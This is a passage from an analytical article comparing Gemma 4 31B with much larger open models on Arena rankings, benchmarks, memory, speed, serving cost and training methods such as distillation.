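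GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are a useful check on how much agreement to expect, because both are very large and they were one point apart on the Arena at Gemma's launch. In Z.ai's tests they are also close on exams, with 86.0 and 87.6 on GPQA Diamond and 92.7 and 92.5 on AIME. They are far apart on long tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, GLM-5 finished with $4,432 and Kimi K2.5 with $1,198. On Tool-Decathlon, a set of long jobs that require many tools, GLM-5 scored 39.2 and Kimi K2.5 scored 27.8.

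So two models can tie on the Arena and differ widely in agentic work, even when both are very large. The 31B's poor software engineering results are a good reason not to choose it for that work, but they do not show that voters misjudged its conversational answers.

On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, however, the 31B scores about 10 points below GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and the large Qwen model, which are within 2 points of one another. The 31B does not yet match these three large models from the top of the April leaderboard on hard questions that a model must answer from what it has learned.

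## How much smaller is it really?

Gemma 4 31B needs far less memory than GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 because it has far fewer total parameters, but it does nearly as much arithmetic for each token because it has nearly as many active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights as released | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | 64 GB | 62 billion |
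| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2B | 3.8B | 52 GB | 7.6 billion |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 807 GB | 34 billion |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 40B | 1,510 GB | 80 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 32B | 595 GB | 64 billion |

The memory figures for Gemma come from Google DeepMind. The other download sizes come from Willison's posts on GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5. The last column uses the rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

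By total parameters, the gaps are as large as Google's chart suggests:

- GLM-5: 744 / 31 = 24 times as large
- Kimi K2.5: 1,000 / 31 ≈ 32 times
- Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B: 397 / 31 ≈ 13 times

Gemma 4 31B's size advantage almost disappears when measured by operations per token. It does about 22% less arithmetic than GLM-5 and 3% less than Kimi K2.5, but 82% more than the large Qwen model. Only the 26B-A4B is small in both parameter count and operations per token, with about an eighth of the 31B's operations.

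The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so the estimates suit short exchanges like those on the Arena better than long documents.

The total computation for an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes, and the 31B writes fewer than DeepSeek V3.2 or GLM-4.7. Multiplying the output tokens that Artificial Analysis counted on its April index by operations per token gives about 2.4 quintillion operations for the 31B, 4.5 quintillion for DeepSeek V3.2 (37 billion active parameters) and 10.7 quintillion for GLM-4.7 (32 billion). Both DeepSeek and GLM scored three points higher than the 31B on the index, but they used two to four times as much computation. The large Qwen model could write 1.8 times as many tokens as the 31B before it used more computation.

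### The "20x" claim

Google claims that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size". For the 31B, that means models with at least 620 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3.2 Exp Thinking is one such model, and it scored 26 points below the 31B on Google's launch chart. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists the DeepSeek V3.2 models at 671 billion parameters, 21.6 times as many as the 31B.

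Kimi K2 Thinking is an even better example. It has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*), but it was not among the six highest-ranked open models when Gemma 4 came out, so it ranked below both Gemma models.

Arena's board of 18 November 2026 still has several very large open models below the 31B:

| Model | Rank | Total parameters, compared with the 31B | Active parameters, compared with the 31B |
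|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 80th | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 Instant | 116th | 32 times | 1.0 times |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 119th | 32 times | 1.0 times |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 122nd | 18 times | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp Thinking | 125th | 22 times | 1.2 times |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 127th | 22 times | 1.2 times |

So the claim is true of some models that size, though not of GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5 Thinking.

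Age matters as well as size. When the 31B launched, it ranked above two much larger models from late 2025, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and roughly level with two from early 2026, Kimi K2.5 (January) and GLM-5 (February). Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5 have the same total and active parameter counts, yet only the newer one ranked above the 31B.

If we count active parameters instead, "20x" becomes 1.2x for DeepSeek V3.2. The dense Llama 3.1 405B, in 247th place on the board, is much larger in both total and active parameters. It needs 13 times as much memory and computation as the 31B, but it dates from 2024.

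The case for a size advantage is stronger for the 26B-A4B. It scored 17 points above DeepSeek V3.2 Exp Thinking on the launch chart, with about 1/27 of the total parameters and 1/10 of the active parameters.

### What the memory saving allows

Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 31 billion parameters take up a little over 60 GB. GLM-5 and the large Qwen model also use 16 bits per parameter, but Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with most of its weights already at about 4 bits. Kimi K2.5's download is therefore smaller than GLM-5's, and only about nine times the size of the 31B's. If we also shrink the 31B to 4 bits, the ratio goes back up to 31 (595 GB / 19.2 GB).

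These sizes determine what hardware each model needs. Most of the requirements below come from the *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, *GLM-5* and *Kimi K2.5* guides for vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers. The 16-bit Qwen figure comes from the documentation for SGLang, a similar program.

| Model and precision | Weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, 4-bit | 19.2 GB | one 24 GB graphics card |
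| Gemma 4 31B, 16-bit | 64 GB | one 80 GB Nvidia H100 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, 4-bit | 239 GB | one 288 GB AMD MI350X |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, 16-bit | 807 GB | 16 H100s in two machines |
| Kimi K2.5, about 4-bit | 595 GB | eight 141 GB Nvidia H200s, or about 640 GB in total |
| GLM-5, 8-bit | about 770 GB | eight H200s |
| GLM-5, 16-bit | 1,510 GB | 16 H200s in two machines |

The size of the 8-bit GLM-5 is an estimate based on a test by the cloud company Vultr, in which the model took up 89.43 GiB on each of eight chips.

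The cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far, also takes up memory. Google DeepMind gives a figure of 1.1 GB for 32,000 tokens if the cache uses 8 bits per number. The 4-bit 31B then needs 19.2 + 1.1 = 20.3 GB, which leaves 3.7 GB free on a 24 GB card. A conversation that filled the model's window of about 256,000 tokens would need up to eight times as much cache, probably too much to fit on the card alongside the model.

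On an H100, the 16-bit weights leave 16 GB of memory, enough for about 14 simultaneous conversations of 32,000 tokens, though fewer in practice because the software also needs some memory. vLLM's *Qwen3.5 27B* recommends two H100s or one H200 for running the slightly smaller Qwen 3.5 27B at 16 bits. One H100 can therefore run Gemma 4 31B, but it may have too little memory for a busy service.

Home users can also run the much larger models. For Kimi K2.5, Willison suggested two $10,000 Mac Studios, each with 512 GB of memory. The smallest version of the large Qwen model is 94.2 GB, but it stores most parameters in about 1 bit each, which usually reduces quality a good deal.

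Quantisation could also make the 31B slightly worse. Google DeepMind trained its 4-bit version to work at the lower precision and describes the loss of quality as minimal. The 4-bit version is the one that fits on a graphics card, but the Arena has no separate entry for it, so the third place may not apply to it.

### Why a dense model writes more slowly

Before a chip can calculate with a parameter, it has to fetch it from memory. When a model writes for a single user, the fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which puts a ceiling on its speed:

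tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters

In the Nvidia forum thread *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, a user estimated the maximum speed of Kimi K2.5 on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that can read 273 GB per second. The model has 32 billion active parameters, which take up about 16 GB at 4 bits, so the ceiling is 273 / 16, or about 17 tokens per second. Another user advised multiplying by 0.75 to allow for overheads, which gives about 13. This is close to the 12 tokens per second reported in the thread for dense models of 32 billion parameters on one Spark. Kimi K2.5 would need a cluster of eight Sparks, because it does not fit on four.

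The same sum shows the difference between the two Gemma models. At 4 bits, the 31B has to read 19.2 GB for every token and the 26B-A4B only 2.8 GB:

- Gemma 4 31B: 273 / 19.2 ≈ 14 tokens per second
- Gemma 4 26B-A4B: 273 / 2.8 ≈ 98 tokens per second

The 26B-A4B, an MoE model, takes up almost the same amount of memory as the 31B but could generate text up to seven times as fast. At launch, Google presented the 26B-A4B as the fast model and the 31B as the one for quality.

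On commercial services the gap is much smaller. With thinking turned off, the 31B generated 61 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B vs Qwen3.5 4B*, and the 26B-A4B generated 80 in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Gemma 4 26B A4B*. One likely reason is that these services answer many users at once. The chip can fetch a dense model's parameters once for the whole group, but in an MoE model different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chip has to fetch more experts than it would for one user.

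We can estimate how quickly this happens in the 26B-A4B, which picks 8 of 128 experts per token. If the choices were independent and evenly spread, the share of experts needed for a group of n tokens would be:

1 − (1 − 8/128)^n

| Tokens processed together | Share of experts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 64 | 98% |

With 64 users, the chip reads nearly the whole MoE model at every step, as it would a dense one, so the MoE model loses most of its advantage in memory reads. It is still cheaper to run because it does far less arithmetic.

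Speed can depend more on the provider than on the model. ModelIndex's *Gemma 4 31B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives measured speeds for ten services that offer the 31B, ranging from 30 tokens per second at DeepInfra to 343 at SambaNova, with a median of 75. For Kimi K2.5, Artificial Analysis measured 46 and 47 tokens per second at two providers and 184 at Microsoft Azure in September 2026. The ranges overlap, as expected for two models with almost the same number of active parameters. The 31B won't necessarily generate tokens faster than Kimi K2.5, although shorter answers would finish sooner.

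### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens each time the main model's weights are read from memory. A small, fast model called a drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. In the standard method this does not change the quality of the text, because the main model accepts or replaces each guess.

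Google DeepMind released a drafter with each Gemma 4 model. The one for the 31B has about 500 million parameters, less than 2% of the main model's size. It also reuses the main model's latest internal results and its cache, so it does not have to process the whole conversation itself.

Google DeepMind's technical report doesn't give a figure for the speed gained, but results for the larger models give an idea. In vLLM's tests, GLM-5 averaged 2.74 tokens per pass on one set of AMD chips, with three tokens drafted each time. The 4-bit version of the large Qwen model went from 119 to 219 tokens per second on a single chip, an increase of 84%, though the faster run also used a more compact cache.

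When serving one user, a dense model should gain more from drafting than an MoE model. The 31B reads the same parameters whether it checks one token or four. In the 26B-A4B, four tokens could use 23% of the experts instead of the 6% that one token uses, so each pass takes longer. The share is probably lower in real text, because neighbouring tokens tend to use some of the same experts.

Drafting requires extra arithmetic. If GLM-5 checks four positions to produce 2.74 tokens, it does about 46% more work per token than it would without a drafter. A chip serving one user has spare capacity for this, but a busy server may not. According to vLLM, drafting reduces the large Qwen model's total output under heavy load. Drafting can therefore make the 31B feel much faster on a home computer without making it much cheaper for a company to serve.

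### What the models cost to use

If prices followed computation, the 31B would cost about as much per token as Kimi K2.5 and nearly twice as much as the large Qwen model. In fact it is far cheaper than both. Arena's list of 14 May 2026 has a single blended price for each model. Gemma's $0.34 matches a mix of three output tokens to one input token at the usual prices of $0.14 and $0.40:

(0.14 + 3 × 0.40) / 4 ≈ $0.34 per million tokens

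The table uses GLM-5.1 in place of GLM-5 because the two are the same size. The Qwen price uses the same mix, with the input price of $0.50 and output price of $3.60 listed in ApX's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*.

| Model | Blended price per million tokens | Price compared with the 31B | Operations per token compared with the 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 Instant | $1.52 | 4.5 times | 1.0 times |
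| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | $2.83 | 8.3 times | 0.5 times |
| GLM-5.1 | $3.65 | 10.7 times | 1.3 times |

Memory probably explains some of the difference. A provider can add capacity for the 31B one chip at a time, while each copy of GLM-5 takes up eight large chips. GLM-5 also leaves room for fewer conversations per chip. In Vultr's test, eight Nvidia B200s running GLM-5 had space for about 691,000 tokens, or 21 conversations of 32,000 tokens. A single H100 running the 31B could hold up to 14 conversations of that length.

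But a larger model can cost less to use. DeepSeek V3.2 has 22 times as many parameters as the 31B, and the price-comparison site LM Market Cap lists it at $0.27 for input and $0.40 for output, compared with $0.22 and $0.55 for the 31B. On Arena's mix of input and output, DeepSeek V3.2 costs $0.37 and the 31B costs $0.47.

Providers also charge very different amounts for the same model. On 26 November 2026, ModelIndex's prices for the 31B ranged from about $0.22 to $0.96 on this mix, excluding one listing the site marks as suspect. Competition and profit margins evidently affect the price a great deal, so the 31B's low price is only weak evidence of what it costs to run.

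## Is this a result about small dense models or about one model?

Most other small dense models rank far below Gemma 4 31B, which suggests that its rank doesn't come mainly from being small and dense.

### Other dense models of the same size

The table lists dense open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. The scores are Arena's from mid-November 2026, and the ranks are from its 18 November leaderboard.

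| Dense model | Developer | Released | Score | Points behind the 31B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | April 2026 | 1452 ± 7 | – | 80th |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | 1434 ± 5 | 18 | 112th to 114th |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | August 2026 | 1425 ± 10 | 27 | 126th |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Alibaba | February 2026 | 1408 ± 4 | 44 | 158th or 159th |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | March 2025 | 1365 ± 4 | 87 | 206th |
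| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Mistral | June 2025 | 1357 ± 5 | 95 | 216th |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 1347 ± 9 | 105 | 229th |
| Granite 4.2 30B | IBM | by September 2026 | 1340 ± 11 | 112 | 241st |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Allen Institute | December 2025 | 1329 ± 6 | 123 | 252nd |

The rows for Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B are probable matches, based on company, licence, price and number of votes. Google's launch chart showed Qwen 3.5 27B at 1404, close to the November figure.

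All the gaps are larger than their combined uncertainty. Voters would prefer the 31B to Qwen3.8 27B about 53% of the time and to Olmo 3.1 32B about 67%. These nine models are nearly equal in size, but their scores span 123 points. The top six open models at Gemma 4's launch were within 14 points of one another, although the largest had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The models' ages explain only part of the spread in their scores. According to Arena's changelog, Granite 4.2 30B joined the text leaderboard on 1 September, five months after Gemma 4 31B, but scores 112 points lower.

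The two closest rivals are both newer than the 31B, and both beat it on many other tests. In Qwen's own results, Qwen3.8 27B scored 30.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, about the same as GLM-5 and 11 points above the 31B's reported score. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing" because it came within a point of GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). Qwen3.8 27B achieves this partly by generating a lot of text, and Artificial Analysis describes it as slow, very verbose and expensive for its size.

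Muse Glimmer is also stronger than the 31B at long tasks. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists it at 75.5 on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, against 54.2 for the 31B. Muse Glimmer is about two points behind on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. In the same table, the 31B scores 66.6 on SWE-bench Verified, almost 15 points more than Alibaba reported, so Alibaba's agent software may well have put Gemma at a disadvantage.

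Gemma has the highest Arena score of the three models but the lowest score on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Model | Arena score | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1452 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1434 | 73.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 1425 | 51.7 |

Small dense models from other companies can therefore compete with much larger ones, but their results come from tests of coding and reasoning, while Gemma's third place comes from Arena users' votes.

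Google seems to have been good at making small models that Arena voters like since well before Gemma 4. Gemma 3 27B still scores 7 points above the original DeepSeek V3, which has 25 times as many parameters and came out three months earlier. Gemma 3n E4B, a model for phones, is level with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 1318. Gemma 3 27B leads OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 47 points, even though it scored only 10 on Artificial Analysis's April index and gpt-oss-20b scored about 24.

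Google has not released a general-purpose successor that would show whether it can repeat Gemma 4 31B's ranking. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced another size in June, but Arena's changelog does not list it. In December, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) described a specialised biology model still based on Gemma 4.

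### The 31B and its mixture-of-experts sibling

The comparison with Gemma 4 26B-A4B comes closest to a controlled test of density. The two models share a tokeniser and a thinking mode and are close in total size, but the 26B-A4B uses about an eighth as many parameters per token.

In Google DeepMind's table for 19 June, the 31B led by 13 points, which means voters would prefer it about 52% of the time. Given the uncertainty in both scores, the true lead could be from 2 to 24 points. Even 24 points would be less than the 31B's lead over most dense models of its size.

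An older pair of Alibaba models shows a similar result. Qwen3-32B is dense, and Qwen3-30B-A3B is an MoE model with about a tenth as many active parameters. The dense model leads by 20 points, plus or minus 10. However, Alibaba's July 2025 update of the MoE model scores 1382, which is 55 points above the original and 35 above the dense model. The update answers without thinking first, which may account for some of the gain, but its parameter count did not change.

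Density therefore seems to add perhaps 10 to 20 points to a model's Arena score, much less than the differences between developers or between rounds of training. If the 31B had scored 15 points lower at launch, it would have been at 1436, below the six highest open models but still 32 points above Qwen 3.5 27B.

The 31B's advantage over its sibling is much larger on harder tests. The table also includes the dense 12B model. All three models had thinking switched on.

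| Test | 31B (dense) | 26B-A4B (MoE) | 12B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 77.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 85.2 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 82.3 | 78.8 |
| IFBench | 76.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Big Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 74.4 | 64.8 | 53.0 |
| Codeforces rating | 2150 | 1718 | 1659 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 36.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
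| Tau2, telecom | 69.3 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| MRCR v2 at 128k | 66.4 | 44.1 | 43.4 |

The 31B and the 26B-A4B differ by less than 3 points on the first three tests, but the 31B scores more than twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal Bench Hard. Codeforces ratings use the same 400-point scale as chess, so the 31B's 432-point lead implies about a 92% chance of beating the 26B-A4B in a contest. Arena voters, however, rate the two models nearly equally.

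These results do not isolate density, because the 31B also has 22% more total parameters and probably took far more computation to train. A common estimate for training is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If Google DeepMind trained the 31B and the 26B-A4B on the same amount of text, the 31B needed about eight times as much computation. The technical report lists 10,240 chips for the 31B and 6,144 of the same type for the 26B-A4B, but not how long either run took or how many tokens each model was trained on. A cleaner test would compare the 31B with an MoE model of the same total size trained with the same amount of computation.

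Comparing the 12B with the 26B-A4B helps a little, because the 12B has about half as many total parameters but three times as many active ones. The 12B does better on Terminal Bench Hard, IFBench and the telecom part of Tau2, and worse on most of the exams. This may be because stored parameters help a model remember facts, while active ones help it keep track of a long task. The evidence is thin, because the lead on Terminal Bench Hard is only 4 points and Google DeepMind designed the 12B differently, without separate components for encoding images and sound.

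The 12B also lets us check the rule of thumb that an MoE model performs about as well as a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of the MoE's total and active parameters. For the 26B-A4B, this is √(25.2 × 3.8) ≈ 10 billion, so the 12B should be slightly better. But the 26B-A4B does better on seven of the ten tests in the table, so for these two models the rule underestimates what the inactive parameters contribute.

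In April, Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family. The dense 27B scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, while an MoE model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters scored 37. A larger MoE model, with 122 billion total and 10 billion active, only matched the dense one. A dense architecture seems to help small models with difficult work, but it is not the main reason for Gemma's place on the Arena.

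### What changed since Gemma 3

In June, the 31B scored 85 points more than Gemma 3 27B with about 15% more parameters. Google DeepMind's technical report discloses little about the causes:

| Possible cause | Disclosed by Google DeepMind | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | Gemma 4 has one and Gemma 3 does not | How much it adds to the Arena score |
| Post-training, which teaches the model to answer users | An approach "similar" to Gemma 3's, with carefully selected data | The data, the reward methods and the amount of training |
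| Pre-training data | Web pages, code and images, up to January 2025 | The number of tokens and the mixture |
| Architecture | Changes that mostly save memory on long texts | Any effect on quality |
| Distillation | Nothing about Gemma 4 | Whether there was a teacher, and which model it was |

Thinking mode, the most visible change, probably accounts for a minority of the gain over Gemma 3. In Artificial Analysis's April tests, the 31B scored 39 with thinking and 32 without, while Gemma 3 scored 10. Without thinking, the 31B kept about three quarters of the 29-point improvement and used 7.1 million output tokens instead of 39 million. Training a model to reason may also improve its direct answers, so some of the remaining 22 points could be an indirect benefit of that training.

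Thinking does not reliably raise a model's Arena score either. Several models appear on the leaderboard in two versions, with these scores in mid-November:

| Model | With thinking | Without thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1450 | 1431 | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 1496 | +7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1423 | 1425 | −2 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | 1386 | 1392 | −6 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B (July 2025) | 1400 | 1422 | −22 |
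| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 1369 | 1399 | −30 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1286 | 1329 | −43 |

The last three pairs are separately trained models, so thinking alone does not explain their differences. Still, the largest gain in the table is 19 points. If thinking helped Gemma 4 by a similar amount, more than 60 of its 85 points came from something else.

The previous generation improved by nearly as much without a thinking mode. Gemma 2 27B has 1290 points and Gemma 3 27B has 1365, a gain of 75 at the same size.

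That leaves data and training methods as the most likely main causes, which is also Raschka's guess. Alibaba's July 2025 update of Qwen3 235B-A22B shows that such changes can matter a lot. Without added parameters, it gained 20 Arena points over the original when both answered without thinking, and the thinking version rose from 20 to 30 on the Artificial Analysis index. It is still an inference that Google's gain had the same source, and there is no basis for dividing the 85 points between pre-training and post-training.

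The architecture is a weaker candidate for explaining Gemma 4 31B's rank. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* describes Meta's model as Gemma-like in design. That model is also dense and almost the same size, yet it scores 27 points lower.

### Distillation from a larger model

Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In ordinary pre-training, the model sees a piece of text and learns to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to many possible tokens. If q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's, training tries to make these quantities small:

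- ordinary training: −log q(actual next token)
- distillation: −Σ p(token) × log q(token), added up over the possible tokens

Suppose a text reads "the cat sat on the mat". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "mat" was right. If a teacher gives "mat" 60%, "floor" 15% and "sofa" 10%, the student also learns that the other two were reasonable. Each token provides more information, so the student can learn more from the same amount of data. Later in training, developers can also have a teacher write example answers for the student to learn from.

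Google DeepMind wrote that it followed "a similar pre-training as Gemma 3", so Gemma 4 probably had a teacher model too, although the Gemma 4 technical report never mentions one. Google's product page says the models are "built from Gemini 3 research and technology", which could equally mean distillation from Gemini or shared code, data or methods.

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, one of the 31B's closest rivals, from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face. The evidence that Qwen3.8 27B, another close rival, was distilled is weaker. The newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* uses the phrase "distilled descendants", which implies that the 27B was distilled from the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. But the newsletter also describes the larger model's training methods as undisclosed, and Alibaba's model card lists only pre-training and post-training.

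A strong teacher model does not guarantee its student a high rank. Raschka thinks Muse Glimmer's teacher was probably Muse Spark, a closed model that scored about 1489 on the Arena in November. Muse Glimmer scores 64 points lower than that, and it also scores below Gemma 4 31B. Qwen3.8 27B also trails its supposed teacher, with a score of 52 against the teacher's 58 on the August version of the Artificial Analysis index.

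If Gemma 4 31B did learn from a large Gemini model, its third place shows that users can often do without a large model, but developers may still need one for training. Once trained, the student runs without its teacher, so anyone who downloads it gets the full memory savings. But someone first had to train the teacher, and a better student may need a better teacher. The cost of training the large model would then be part of the cost of developing the small one, though the parameter count doesn't include it.

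Distillation would also change what the comparison with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 means. Google has much larger closed models to distill from, and the chips to train them. Gemma's tie with Z.ai's and Moonshot's largest models could reflect how far Google's best models were ahead of theirs, as well as how little size matters.

### Equal capability with fewer parameters

Whatever the cause of Gemma's gain, developers have been getting the same performance from steadily smaller models. Xiao and colleagues tried to measure the trend in a 2024 paper, *Densing Law of LLMs*. They trained a series of reference models of different sizes and fitted a curve that predicts benchmark performance from size. They then used the curve to work out how large a reference model would have to be to match a given open model, and defined:

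capability density = size of the matching reference model / actual size

Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three months. "Density" here means ability per parameter, not whether a model is dense or MoE. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

The Gemma family roughly fits this rate. Gemma 3 4B scores 1303 on the Arena, 13 points above Gemma 2 27B, which came out about nine months earlier. At least matching the older model's score with about a seventh of the parameters after nine months works out to one doubling about every three months.

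The next step is harder to measure. Google DeepMind says Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters, 13 months later. That means capability per parameter doubled every 3.6 months if we count the E2B's 2.3 billion effective parameters, or every 5 months if we count all 5 billion. The comparison also favors the E2B because it had thinking switched on. It scored higher on AIME (37.5 to 20.8) but lower on MMLU Pro (60.0 to 67.6).

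The trend alone cannot explain why the 31B tied with GLM-5. At the rate Xiao and colleagues found, closing a 24-fold difference in size, which is between four and five doublings, would take about 14 months, but GLM-5 was only two months older. The trend describes the best model for its size at each date, so it does not imply that GLM-5 used its 744 billion parameters well.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind, and found that the single-card models caught up within about a year. Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results are consistent with that. Qwen 3.5 27B matched OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and Gemma 4 31B matched it at the low setting, about six to eight months after GPT-5's release. Compressed copies of the Qwen and Gemma models can run on a MacBook.

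Small models have not kept up in factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 scored −10 at both settings, more than 30 points above Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The large Qwen 3.5 model scored −30, 12 points above the 27B version. Artificial Analysis concluded that small models cannot close this gap by reasoning for longer.

The largest open models have also kept improving. In April, Qwen 3.5 27B was 9 points behind the best open model on the index, GLM-5.1. In August, Qwen3.8 27B was 8 points behind Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests in between, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable, but small dense models were catching up with the largest models from a few months earlier much faster than with the current ones.
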